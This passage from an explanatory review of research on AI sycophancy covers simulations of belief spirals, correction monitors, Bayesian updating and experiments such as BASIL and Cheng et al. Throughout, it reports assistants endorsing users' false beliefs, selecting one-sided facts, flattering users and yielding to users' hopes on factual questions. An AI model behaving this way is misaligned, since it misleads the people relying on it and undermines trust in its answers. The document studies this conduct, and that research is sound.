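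Suppose a user correctly infers that π is 0.9. The assistant supports true opinions 96% of the time and false ones 94% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a supportive report is only about 1.02. The user would need more than 200 supportive reports to go from 50% to 99% confidence, which is more than the conversation contains. If π is 0.3, the assistant supports 72% of true opinions and 58% of false ones. The ratio is then about 1.24, and 22 supportive reports with none against would be enough. The user is right to listen to this less sycophantic assistant because most of its reports are honest, but doing so means that an unlucky run of sycophantic reports can mislead them.

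A real user also has to discover the value of π. Heavy sycophancy is easy to spot because the assistant hardly ever contradicts them, but mild sycophancy looks much like honest reporting that happens to favour their view. In the simulations, an assistant that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, generally misled suspicious users less often than the sycophantic one. The exception was when it invented evidence at least 80% of the time. Its errors were then harder to detect because they didn't follow what the user said.

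Suspicion is more useful than these results may suggest. If a user starts at 50% and has correct beliefs about how the assistant works, probability theory implies that they can reach 99% confidence in the false answer in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over all the values of π they considered possible. In Konigsberg's replication, the rate for suspicious users was below 0.2% at every setting. This is consistent with the original finding of a small increase, because the replication ran only 800 to 1,500 shorter conversations per setting and could easily miss differences between such rare events.

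Rare events can still matter if enough people use assistants. The technology news site The Decoder quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

With both remedies combined, suspicious users talked to an assistant that could report only true facts. Spirals remained rare, but they increased with π and were significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. Surprisingly, this assistant misled suspicious users more often than the one that could invent evidence.

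The table below shows how often each kind of assistant supports the user's opinion, and how much weight someone who knows its habits should give its reports. The two sycophantic assistants have π = 1.

| Assistant | Supports a true opinion | Supports a false opinion | Ratio for a supportive report | Ratio for a contrary report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1/1.5 |
| Selects true facts | 84% | 64% | 1.3 | 1/2.25 |
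| Invents evidence | 100% | 100% | 1 | never happens |

A user can detect an assistant that invents evidence because it never contradicts them. An assistant that selects true facts must contradict the user whenever both pieces of evidence go against their opinion, which happens in 16% of rounds if the opinion is true and 36% if it is false. These contradictions make the assistant look more like an impartial one, so the user finds it harder to estimate π.

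A supportive fact from the truthful assistant still deserves some weight, but with a ratio of 1.3 instead of 1.5. A contrary fact deserves more weight than it would from an impartial assistant, because the user can infer that the assistant had nothing more supportive to report. Someone who knew exactly how the assistant chose its facts could eventually learn the truth from it. The danger is that a user who is still working out how the assistant chooses facts will give the supportive ones too much weight.

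The suspicious user in the model knows exactly how a sycophantic assistant would choose each report and always adjusts for it correctly. No warning could give a real person these advantages. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on real people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. The labels reduced trust in a sycophantic assistant but did not reliably reduce its influence.

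### Stepping in when a user grows too certain

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, used the Chandra model to test a remedy that doesn't require the user to be suspicious. They counted a conversation as a spiral if the user was more than 90% confident in the false answer. With π at 0.9, 53.6% of 50-round conversations were spirals. They then added a monitor that detects when a user is becoming certain too quickly. It first pushes the user's beliefs back towards uncertainty. If the user seems to resist, it restores their beliefs to an earlier, less certain state. The monitor reduced the spiral rate to 9.0%.

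Another version eliminated spirals, but it left users at about 50% confidence on average. Beaumaster and Schrater rightly count that as a failure, since it prevented false certainty by keeping people from learning anything.

They also compared users who wanted the truth with users who wanted validation. When the monitor corrected them, 0.8% of truth-seekers and 38.7% of validation-seekers still spiralled. But the simulation assumed that validation-seekers would undo 60% of each correction, so it doesn't show whether real users differ this much. Corrections in the simulation also change a user's beliefs directly, whereas a real assistant can only offer reasons for doubt, which the person is free to ignore. Beaumaster and Schrater later replaced the simulated assistant with GPT-4o, set to be highly sycophantic, but kept the simulated users.

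### When users pass their beliefs on

Konigsberg added a second person to the model. After 50 rounds with the assistant, the user has a ten-round conversation with a listener who has heard nothing about the subject. The user reports what they now believe, without trying to please or deceive anyone, and the listener treats these reports as honest evidence.

Konigsberg measured "contagion" by comparing the listener's average confidence in the truth with what it would have been had the user talked to an impartial assistant. With a fully sycophantic assistant that could invent evidence, naive users left their listeners 11.4 percentage points less confident. Suspicious users left theirs 9.8 points less confident, even though almost none of those users had become convinced of the false answer. Konigsberg concludes that suspicion protects the user but hardly protects the people they talk to. The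 suggested reason is that a suspicious user's moderate opinions sound sensible, so listeners accept them when they would have challenged more extreme ones.

That may happen in real life, but it can't explain the result, because the listener in the model trusts every user equally and never challenges anyone. Konigsberg's measure of contagion explains it better. Ten reports of this strength from a user who is certain of the truth raise a listener's confidence from 50% to about 65% on average. An undecided user's reports point each way equally often, so the listener stays at 50% on average. The measure counts this 15-point gap as contagion, although the undecided user has not spread a false belief.

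Naive users with a fully sycophantic assistant produce the same average as suspicious users but do more harm. About half of them become convinced of the truth and half of the falsehood, so their listeners also average 50%, but many of those listeners have moved towards the false answer. By contrast, much of the contagion from suspicious users is knowledge that they never gained and so couldn't share. This harms their friends, but less than being misled would.

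Limiting the assistant to true facts reduced contagion from naive users by about 85%, to 1.6 points at the highest level of sycophancy. When the user was also suspicious, Konigsberg could not detect any contagion.

*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models a network of people influenced by both assistants and one another. Without intervention, the simulated network stayed stuck in a false belief. It escaped when a few of its best-connected members became "teachers" who moved steadily towards the truth and ignored their neighbours' opinions. If the teachers' own initial false belief was strong enough, a few who learned quickly were more effective than many who learned slowly. Because the model assumes that the teachers will find the truth, it helps explain how a correction might spread, but not how anyone surrounded by sycophantic assistants would come to make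 one.

Other versions alter the assistant or how beliefs change. Ghosh and colleagues describe an extension by Gallacher in which the assistant becomes more sycophantic when the user is satisfied, and this feedback speeds up the spiral. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) replaces separate rounds with continuous change and finds that a user's opinion can settle in either of two stable states, one of them delusional.

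### From ideal reasoners to real people

These models are useful for refuting general claims, such as that a sycophantic assistant can mislead only careless thinkers, or that an assistant can't do harm if everything it says is true. The simulations provide thousands of counterexamples, and one is enough to disprove such a claim.

These rates don't measure how often real people are misled, because they depend on choices such as the 60% and 40% chances, two pieces of evidence per round and conversations of 100 rounds. The Decoder makes a similar point about reducing complex beliefs to a single question with two answers. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the chat logs of people who showed delusional thinking, but we can't use such logs to estimate how common the problem is among users in general.

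Real people need not be vulnerable just because perfect reasoners are, although Konigsberg argues that they must be. The naive user reasons perfectly from a false belief about the assistant, and some ordinary failings would protect such a user. For example, a stubborn user who gave each report half its proper weight would need a lead of 23 supportive reports to pass 99% confidence, while the perfect reasoner needs 12. People can also ask a friend, look something up or lose interest. Others may be more vulnerable than the model's user, perhaps because they enjoy being agreed with.

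Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) provides the best evidence that people can respond quite differently. The researchers gave 1,510 people a selection from 30 decision tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings or estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or discussed the decision with a chatbot first. The chatbot did select its arguments, and on average 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning.

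If people had simply added up these arguments, those leaning in opposite directions should have moved further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people further the way they were already leaning. Instead, the gap between the two sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, from about 1.03. People who used the chatbot were also slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

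Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the chatbot still raising enough points that people had overlooked. Their explanation fits the earlier account of evidence. Someone who leans towards investing in shares has probably already thought of the main reasons to do so, and hearing them again adds little. The 38% of considerations on the other side are more likely to be new. In the simulations, by contrast, every report is new to the user and equally strong.

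Selection still affected the participants, though. When the researchers told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leanings, the share of supportive considerations rose to 77% and the ordinary chatbot's moderating effect disappeared, although people did not become significantly more extreme than those who had used no chatbot. These conversations lasted about three minutes and each concerned a new decision, whereas the simulated users consulted their assistant a hundred times about the same question.

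## When an assistant should give weight to the user's opinion

An assistant's agreement is stronger evidence the less its answer depends on the user's view, but that is no reason for the assistant to ignore what users tell it. Someone who asks about a headache may mention that it is worst in the morning and eases when they stand up. The assistant has no better source for this, and ignoring it to stay independent would make its advice worse. The same goes for people's wishes and circumstances, such as wanting a quiet holiday more than a cheap one.

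A user's authority on their own experience doesn't necessarily extend to its causes. A person with headaches knows when their head hurts, but their belief that a sinus infection is responsible is an opinion, and the assistant may have other evidence. Even when the assistant accepts the user's description, it doesn't confirm it. A reply that begins "since your headaches are worst in the morning" only repeats what the user reported and adds no evidence that the report is accurate.

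### Warranted updating

Warranted updating means changing an answer in proportion to the evidence the user's statement provides, whereas an echo repeats the user's stance however weak the evidence for it.

Suppose a user who is right about 70% of yes/no questions says that the answer to one of them is yes. This has a likelihood ratio of 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3, in favour of yes. An assistant that was 95% confident of no should now be about 89% confident of no, whereas an echoing assistant would say yes regardless of its prior confidence. If the assistant was only 55% confident of no, it should switch to yes, with about 66% confidence.

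Listening to the user in this way makes the assistant more accurate. Suppose the assistant is 95% confident on half the questions and 55% confident on the other half, and the user is right 70% of the time on each half. Suppose also that the assistant's confidence matches its accuracy and that its errors are independent of the user's. It gets 75% of questions right if it ignores the user and 70% if it always repeats the user's answer. If it updates as it should, it keeps its own answer where it is confident, adopts the user's where it is unsure, and gets 82.5% right.

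However, a single verdict can't be both the best available answer and the best available check on the user. The more accurate assistant always gives the user's own answer when it is unsure, so it agrees with 97.5% of the user's correct answers and 52.5% of the mistakes. Its agreement raises the user's confidence from 70% to about 81%, whereas agreement from the assistant that ignored the user would have raised it to 87.5%.

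One should judge an update by the support available when the assistant answered, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. In their work on updating, Shapira and colleagues point out that good evidence sometimes supports a wrong answer and that a baseless assertion can happen to be true. Li and colleagues likewise don't count revising an answer in response to better evidence as sycophancy, but they do count giving way to a bare "Are you sure?"

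### How far a model moves and how far it should

We can only say that a model has moved too far if we know roughly how far it should have moved. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari et al., 2025) calculates this from the model's own estimates on three tasks that involve uncertainty: predicting how an unfinished conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether behaviour would be acceptable in a particular country.

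For each case, they asked the model how probable an outcome was, how probable a piece of evidence would be with and without that outcome, and how probable the outcome was given the evidence. Bayes' rule determines the last probability from the others. Suppose a model estimates that two negotiators have a 40% chance of reaching a deal, and that one side offers a discount in 60% of negotiations that end in a deal and 30% of those that don't. After a discount, it should put the chance of a deal at about 57%.

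The researchers then asked for that last estimate in three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained no opinion. In the second, it included the belief of a person with a common first name that the outcome would occur. In the third, it attributed that belief to the user. The named person serves as a control. Neither they nor the user has any special knowledge, so a model that merely treats opinions as evidence should shift its estimate by about the same amount for both.

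The first measure, which Atwell and colleagues call descriptive, is the change in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) from one condition to the next. These are the average shifts when the researchers asked for each estimate once:

| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | −0.08 | 0.62 |
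| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All six models moved further for the user than for the third party, and the result held when the researchers averaged five estimates per case. But this extra shift varied widely. A shift of 1.16 multiplies the odds by about 3.2 and would take a model from 50% to 76%, while a shift of 0.07 would take it only to about 52%. About four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's total shift appeared when the prompt attributed the opinion to anyone, whether or not that person was the user.

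Atwell and colleagues note that mentioning one outside opinion, with nobody dissenting, may hint at what the user thinks. If so, the control hides some sycophancy. The control also assumes that a user deserves no more credence than a stranger, which is reasonable for these tasks but would be quite wrong for the person with the headache.

The second measure, the normative one, is whether the user's opinion moves the model's estimate further from the figure given by Bayes' rule. Across all cases, the results were mixed. With single estimates, the opinion changed the typical error by between −3 and +6 percentage points, depending on the model. These changes are small compared with the models' typical errors of 20 to 45 points when the prompt contained no opinion.

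Atwell and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they separated cases in which the model had already overreacted to the evidence from those in which it had underreacted. The user's opinion increased the error after an overreaction and usually reduced it after an underreaction. In the negotiation example, a model that said 65% instead of 57% and then moved to 75% for the user would become less accurate by this standard, while one that moved from 50% to 60% would become more accurate. The result for overreaction tells us little about the models, though, because the researchers selected cases in which the estimate was too high and then rose further, so the error had to increase.

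A more basic limitation is that the Bayesian figure accounts for the evidence but not the user's opinion, which in effect gets a likelihood ratio of 1. A model that sensibly gave that opinion a little weight would therefore score worse than one that gave it none. The measure is a good test of whether a model's estimates are consistent with one another, but not of how much weight the user's opinion deserved.

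The same problem affects the two training methods that Atwell and colleagues tried on the smallest Llama model. Both reward the model for giving the same estimate in all three conditions, which teaches it to ignore opinions rather than weigh them. One method cut the extra shift toward the user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift toward a third party's rose from about zero to 0.66. The other reduced the total shift more reliably, from 1.16 to 0.70 with single estimates and from 0.51 to 0.34 with repeated ones.

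### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues compared the user with sources that deserve more trust than a stranger. They took multiple-choice questions that four frontier models could answer correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had found most plausible. They attributed the sentence to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a reference work or several independent sources.

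The models followed false claims from all of these sources, but they followed experts and reference works far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a more credible source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. But an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than from an acquaintance, which matches the result in *BASIL*.

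The researchers also told the models that a source was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed its false claims more often as the stated accuracy rose. Some of this increase is appropriate. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer a 90% probability and the answer the source endorses 5%. If the source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 2 at 20% accuracy, 9 at 50% and 81 at 90%. The model should keep its own answer in the first two cases and switch in the third, even though the source's claim is false.

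A good model would therefore often follow credible sources and seldom follow unsupported users. Neither of the Claude models compared in the first section did both. Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so even if Opus 5 rejected every false one from a credible source, it accepted at most 54% of the correct ones. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the false suggestions from credible sources. Opus 5 is much better for a user who states mistaken opinions, but much worse for one who pastes in a correction from a textbook.

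Telling models not to be too agreeable with the user had a similar effect. They became less willing to follow other sources as well as the user, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models).

The last experiment looked for a common cause inside two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights (the numbers that training adjusts), about one in ten million, that contributed to sycophantic answers but mattered little for ordinary ones, and set them to zero. On new questions with the same kinds of prompt, the share of answers that gave way to the user fell from 57% to 38% in Llama and from 51% to 29% in Qwen. Performance on reading, general knowledge and programming stayed about the same. Setting 1,000 randomly chosen similar weights to zero had almost no effect.

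The models also became less responsive to credible sources, including those correcting a mistake, although the researchers had used no such examples to choose the weights. In Llama, the operation reduced useful behaviour more than harmful behaviour: average movement towards a credible source's correct answer fell by 53%, and movement towards a user's false answer fell by 35%. In Qwen, the corresponding falls were 25% and 42%, so the harmful behaviour fell more.

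When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same as before. Two selections for sycophancy using different examples overlapped by 70–85%, while selections for sycophancy and plain factual recall overlapped by about 1%. Sycophancy and deference to reliable sources therefore share some weights, but many are separate.

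### Excess updating or approval-seeking

Shapira and colleagues conclude that deference on factual questions is better explained by models giving the user's assertion too much weight than by models seeking approval. Their best evidence against the approval explanation is the private-grader experiment described earlier, in which the user's false claim had a similar effect whether or not the user would see the answer. They also checked that the models had understood the set-up, using a side task in which one choice earned points only if the user would receive the reply.

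This is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to please a particular reader, but weaker evidence about where their habit of agreeing came from. Approval training could leave a model with a general habit of going along with what it reads, even when there is no one to please. The instructions in both conditions also said that only factual correctness would affect the score. If the models believed this, they had no reward to gain from pleasing the user in either condition.

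Other evidence also supports the approval view. Cheng (2025) found that people rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the model again, which gives developers a reason to favour agreement and can lead their training methods to reward it. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) showed that some early models endorsed incorrect sums once the user did, even when they could identify the sums as wrong. A model that is certain of a sum should barely adjust its confidence because of a stranger's opinion. Describing these endorsements as giving too much weight to the user's opinion explains very little if any amount of deference can be described that way.

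A less prominent result from Shapira and colleagues is a better test. In some prompts, the user gave no opinion and only expressed a hope, for instance by saying they would be pleased if the answer were B. A hope is not evidence about a scientific question. Yet these prompts changed 58% of Llama's correct answers, about as many as a stated belief did, and 74% of Qwen's, compared with 51% for a stated belief. An instruction to avoid being overly agreeable cut the effect of hopes to 4% in Llama and 42% in Qwen. The effect of beliefs fell much less, to 22% in Llama and 48% in Qwen, and the effect of a claim with an argument attached fell least.

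This suggests, though not conclusively, that at least two things affect these small models' answers, and that one of them responds to what the user wants. "Please let it be B" is close to an instruction, so the models may have been following it. Merely naming an option can also shift a model's answer, as Yao and colleagues found.

Excess updating probably better describes what current models do when a user states a false belief, and approval is plausibly part of the reason they do it. The experiments don't show how much each contributes to deference. The conclusion also covers only factual claims. Removing the 1,000 weights did not consistently reduce excessive praise or validation of users' personal and moral judgements.

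### Less deferential without being stubborn

If deference and useful updating share a mechanism, a developer who suppresses deference may also impair useful updating. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) tested this in four small open models. After the model answered a question, the user either suggested a wrong answer without support or supplied a reference note. The researchers counted how often the unsupported suggestion made the model abandon a correct answer and how often the note made it correct a wrong one.

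The models abandoned 17% to 74% of their correct answers under pressure, and corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong ones when they saw the note. When the same note began with "I think", every model's correction rate fell by 7 to 15 percentage points. Most of these models gave too much weight to a user's bare opinion and too little to evidence the user supplied.

Training a model to resist pressure often made it ignore evidence too. After this training, one Llama model's rate of giving way to pressure on a fact-checking task fell by 33 points, but its correction rate fell by about 50 points. Training models both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence worked better, though it improved both in only 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

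The trade-off therefore isn't inevitable, and prompting may avoid it more easily than training. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had six models consider what they would answer if the prompt had suggested the opposite. This reduced sycophancy to near zero without making the models less responsive to real evidence. Telling them not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes backfired. The first instruction is probably more selective because considering the opposite opinion offsets the influence of a bare opinion, while a reference note still supports the same answer.

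### Double counting with a rational assistant

Even an assistant that gave the user's opinion exactly the right weight could make the user overconfident. Suppose a user wonders whether a second-hand car has a failing clutch, and both they and the assistant start at even odds. After driving the car, the user is 70% confident that the clutch is failing, which is odds of 7 to 3. The assistant has repair records for that model, which favor a sound clutch by 2 to 1.

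The user says that they are 70% confident and asks what the assistant thinks. A rational assistant combines the two pieces of evidence:

7/3 × 1/2 = 7/6, or about 54%

This is the correct answer given everything that the two of them know. But a user who takes 54% for a fresh opinion will combine it with their own:

7/3 × 7/6 = 49/18, or about 73%

The user has now counted the test drive twice. The repair records were evidence against a failing clutch, yet the assistant's answer has made the user more confident that the clutch is failing. The effect may be worse if the assistant answers in words rather than numbers, because "yes, slightly more likely than not" sounds like agreement.

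The error can also grow over a conversation. Suppose the user reports their new confidence of 73%, and the assistant mistakes this for the strength of the user's own evidence. It combines 73% with the repair records and replies with about 58%, which takes the user to 79%. Two more exchanges take them to 87% and then 96%, although nobody has learned anything new about the car. By then the assistant is no longer rational, because it too is counting the test drive more than once.

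The remedy is for the assistant to form an answer before it sees the user's view and to report that answer separately from the revised one. Here it would report 33% from the repair records alone and 54% after taking account of the test drive. A user who combines their own 70% with the 33% also arrives at 54%, so the two figures agree and the user can see that the assistant's own evidence was against them. (If they hadn't started at even odds, both opinions would include the same starting odds, and the user would have to divide these out once.)

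The revised figure is the better guide to whether to buy the car, but the user can see from the earlier one what the assistant has added. The earlier figure is much like the second opinion from Dellsén's doctor, who sets a colleague's diagnosis aside. It also resolves the difficulty with the more accurate assistant, whose verdicts were weaker confirmation because they already included the user's opinion.

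### Asking before telling

If the user opens with their view, an assistant can't form an answer before seeing it. The simplest precaution is to ask a question instead of stating an opinion. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes. They wrote 40 yes/no questions on debatable topics, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and turned each into ten statements of the same claim or its negation. The statements varied in how certain they sounded and in whether they began with "I" or "the user".

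Three models, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered all 440 prompts. Two grader models then scored the answers from 0 to 15 for sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement. Answers to questions scored close to zero. Answers to statements scored about 3.6 points higher, or 24% of the scale. Among statements, scores were lowest for plain statements, higher for beliefs and highest for convictions, so the models were most sycophantic when users sounded surest. "I believe" also produced more sycophancy than "the user believes".

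Part of the gap between questions and statements may come from the scoring, because a model can hardly agree too much with a view nobody has expressed. The experiments on rewriting prompts are more informative. In a two-step version, one model turned the user's statement into a question and a second model answered only that question. In a one-step version, a single model rewrote the statement as a question and then answered it. Both versions reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and the two-step version worked best.

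We would expect that ordering if a model can't fully set aside an opinion it has already read. It suggests that users who want an independent answer should start a new conversation rather than just ask the assistant to disregard what they said. However, the topics had no agreed answers, so the study shows that the replies became less sycophantic but not that they became more accurate. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, adds that the prompts were artificial and that each exchange had only one turn.

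A question can still reveal the user's view. "Is al dente pasta preferable?" mentions only one side, and "Why is al dente pasta better?" assumes the answer. "How do al dente and soft pasta compare?" reveals less. The user's choice of facts can also reveal a view. For example, a user who suspects a sinus infection might mention their blocked nose but not the new glasses they started wearing the same week.

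Users who withhold their opinion should still share their evidence. The person with the headache should describe when it hurts, what eases it and what else has changed, but leave out their own diagnosis. Once the assistant has answered, they can say what they suspect and why, and ask whether that changes the answer. The size of any change shows how much weight the assistant gave their opinion. If the assistant in the car example had first said 33%, then moved to 80% after hearing that the user was 70% confident, it would have treated the test drive as 8-to-1 evidence, when the user's own confidence implied only 7 to 3.

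## What echoed agreement does to people

A user who knew how often an assistant echoed them could discount its agreement by the right amount. Experiments on other kinds of repeated information suggest that many people wouldn't, even if they had all the facts they needed to do so.

### Repeated information from other sources

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid people to estimate an unknown number. Four computers each produced an imperfect estimate. Participants saw the first computer's estimate and three reports, each averaging that estimate with one from the other three computers. The instructions explained how the reports worked.

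Suppose the four estimates were 100, 20, 40 and 60. The reports would then be 60, 70 and 80. A careful participant can work out the original estimates and average them to get 55. Someone who just averages the four numbers on the screen gets 77.5, because the first estimate is also part of every report. Economists call this error correlation neglect, a form of double counting in which people treat signals that share a source as if they were independent.

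Each participant got a score, with 0 for the careful answer and 1 for the simple average. The median score in the main experiment was 0.68, which in the example means answering about 70. The median was only 0.05 among people who saw independent estimates, so averaging wasn't the difficulty. When participants could earn almost twice as much, the median was still 0.65. It fell to 0.39 in a robustness check and to zero in a simpler version of the task, so the size of the error depends heavily on the set-up. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most participants could do the calculation but approached the problem the wrong way. Drawing their attention to the shared signal had a large effect.

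People make a similar mistake with news. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) describes four experiments in which several reports supported the same conclusion. The reports drew on independent primary sources for some participants and on a single primary source for others. The two groups were equally confident in the conclusion, even when participants had just said that independent sources were more believable.

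A user whose assistant echoes them has only two opinions to combine, their own and the assistant's, which makes the problem more like the simple version that the typical participant got right. But unlike in the cases above, nobody tells the user that the second opinion is a copy of the first. So a user who fails to discount an echo is more likely to be unaware that it is a copy than to be bad at combining evidence.

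### Conviction after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on how sycophantic assistants affect personal judgement. A 2025 preprint covered 1,604 participants, and the version published in *Science* added an experiment, bringing the total to 2,405.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged that the poster was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with an assistant for eight turns. Participants in all three experiments then rated on seven-point scales how far they were in the right and how willing they were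 to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

| Experiment | People | Effect on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a letter to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one. Yet participants rated the quality of the endorsing replies 9–15% higher and were 13% more willing to use the assistant again.

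Warmth doesn't explain these effects. In the first experiment, half of the replies sounded warm and human and half sounded neutral and machine-like, but the tone made no significant difference to people's judgements of themselves. In the second experiment, it didn't matter whether participants believed that the reply came from a person or an AI, although they trusted the source more when they thought it was a person.

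However, the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so the design can't show whether participants felt more in the right because the assistant said they were or because they hadn't heard the other side.

We also can't tell how much of the gap came from endorsement raising people's conviction and how much from disapproval lowering it, because the other assistant always disapproved. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply but found that readers often took it as approval. Disapproval matched the forum's verdict in the imagined disputes, but nobody had established who was at fault in the live conversations, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

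Cheng and colleagues also gave 11 widely used models 2,000 disputes from the forum. The forum had judged the person describing each dispute to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed that person's behaviour in 51% of cases. Even if the models endorsed everyone who was in the right, they would be only about twice as likely to endorse someone in the right as someone in the wrong (100 ÷ 51). Someone who was 50% confident that they were in the right should therefore be at most 66% confident after an endorsement. The assistants in the experiments were designed to endorse everyone, so their endorsements justified no increase in confidence.

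Newer models still do this. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, described each of 1,591 conflicts to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini twice, once from each side. With no special instructions, the model cleared both parties in about 25% of the conflicts.

### Facts move opinions more than flattery does

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one did the opposite. The sycophantic chatbot also led people to rate their own intelligence and empathy higher relative to the average person.

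The researchers found that one-sided facts in the reply made people more extreme and certain, while validation made them enjoy the conversation. This fits the earlier point that selected facts are harder to discount than a bare verdict.

Conlon and Schwardmann found the same ordering in their decision tasks. The share of supportive arguments in a conversation best predicted its effect on people's choices, followed by how much the chatbot agreed, and then by flattery. This evidence is correlational, since they didn't vary the three separately. They also describe a study by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery made people trust an assistant more but left their attitudes to self-driving cars largely unchanged.

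These findings all concern assistants instructed to be sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann report that the standard models in Rathje and colleagues' experiments had no effect on political attitudes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiments, the standard chatbot moved people away from their first leanings. It also made them more certain that they had chosen well, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Accuracy on those tasks rose by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of the added certainty was justified.

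The researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and the average model was about as sycophantic as the chatbot they had used, so an unusually impartial chatbot is unlikely to explain their results. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leanings than people who used it less, so regular users were not more vulnerable.

### Novices with a mistaken diagnosis

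In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to repair two faulty programs, a task in which mistakes had visible consequences. Each program trained a model to sort data into two categories and contained four planted errors. The students had a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other.

The two chatbots behaved alike except when a student revealed a misconception, which the sycophantic one endorsed and the other corrected. Students using the sycophantic chatbot corrected fewer of their mistaken beliefs and performed significantly worse. They over-relied on it in unhelpful ways, such as following irrelevant or incorrect advice, in 47% of their interactions, compared with 3% for the other chatbot.

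Because the chatbots were similar in tone, this design gives better evidence than most that agreement itself can do harm. But it can't separate the effect of a bare endorsement from that of the advice that followed from it. The less sycophantic chatbot could also correct mistakes that an ordinary assistant might have missed, because a separate model had seen the solutions and told both chatbots what the student was getting wrong. Much of the difference may come from students with the more sycophantic chatbot missing those corrections, rather than from any added confidence.

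Afterwards, 71% of the students said that they had noticed no difference between the chatbots, and they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. People can recognise sycophancy when they look for it, though. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who were asked directly rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than the others, which is a very large difference for a psychology experiment. The students in Bo and colleagues' study were busy with a program and, like most people who use an assistant, had no reason to judge whether the chatbot was sycophantic.

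### Longer trials and null results

The effects of one conversation may soon fade, or they may be too small to detect but build up over time. The longest trial of sycophancy so far, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People in three of the groups each had 12 conversations with an assistant about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. The assistant was sycophantic in one group, neutral in another and challenging in the third. A fourth group used no assistant.

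This trial had the neutral comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked, and its results were much milder. People with the sycophantic assistant were more certain of their views than people whose assistant challenged them, but no more certain or less humble than people with the neutral one. In a separate study, 1,099 people discussed a conflict once with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. Those with the sycophantic one were no more inclined to blame the other person and no worse at seeing the other person's point of view.

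The effects that did appear concerned relationships. People with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They were also almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people as the other participants did, which weakens the earlier worry that users of such assistants would stop seeing friends who might disagree with them, though they may still discuss less with those friends. In a one-off study of 592 people, those who had just used a sycophantic assistant felt more strongly that they had already talked their problem through.

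All the assistants had the same instructions about tone, so the difference between the sycophantic and neutral ones comes mainly from affirmation, though the neutral one also had its validating language removed. The researchers attribute much of the effect on satisfaction to people feeling almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives.

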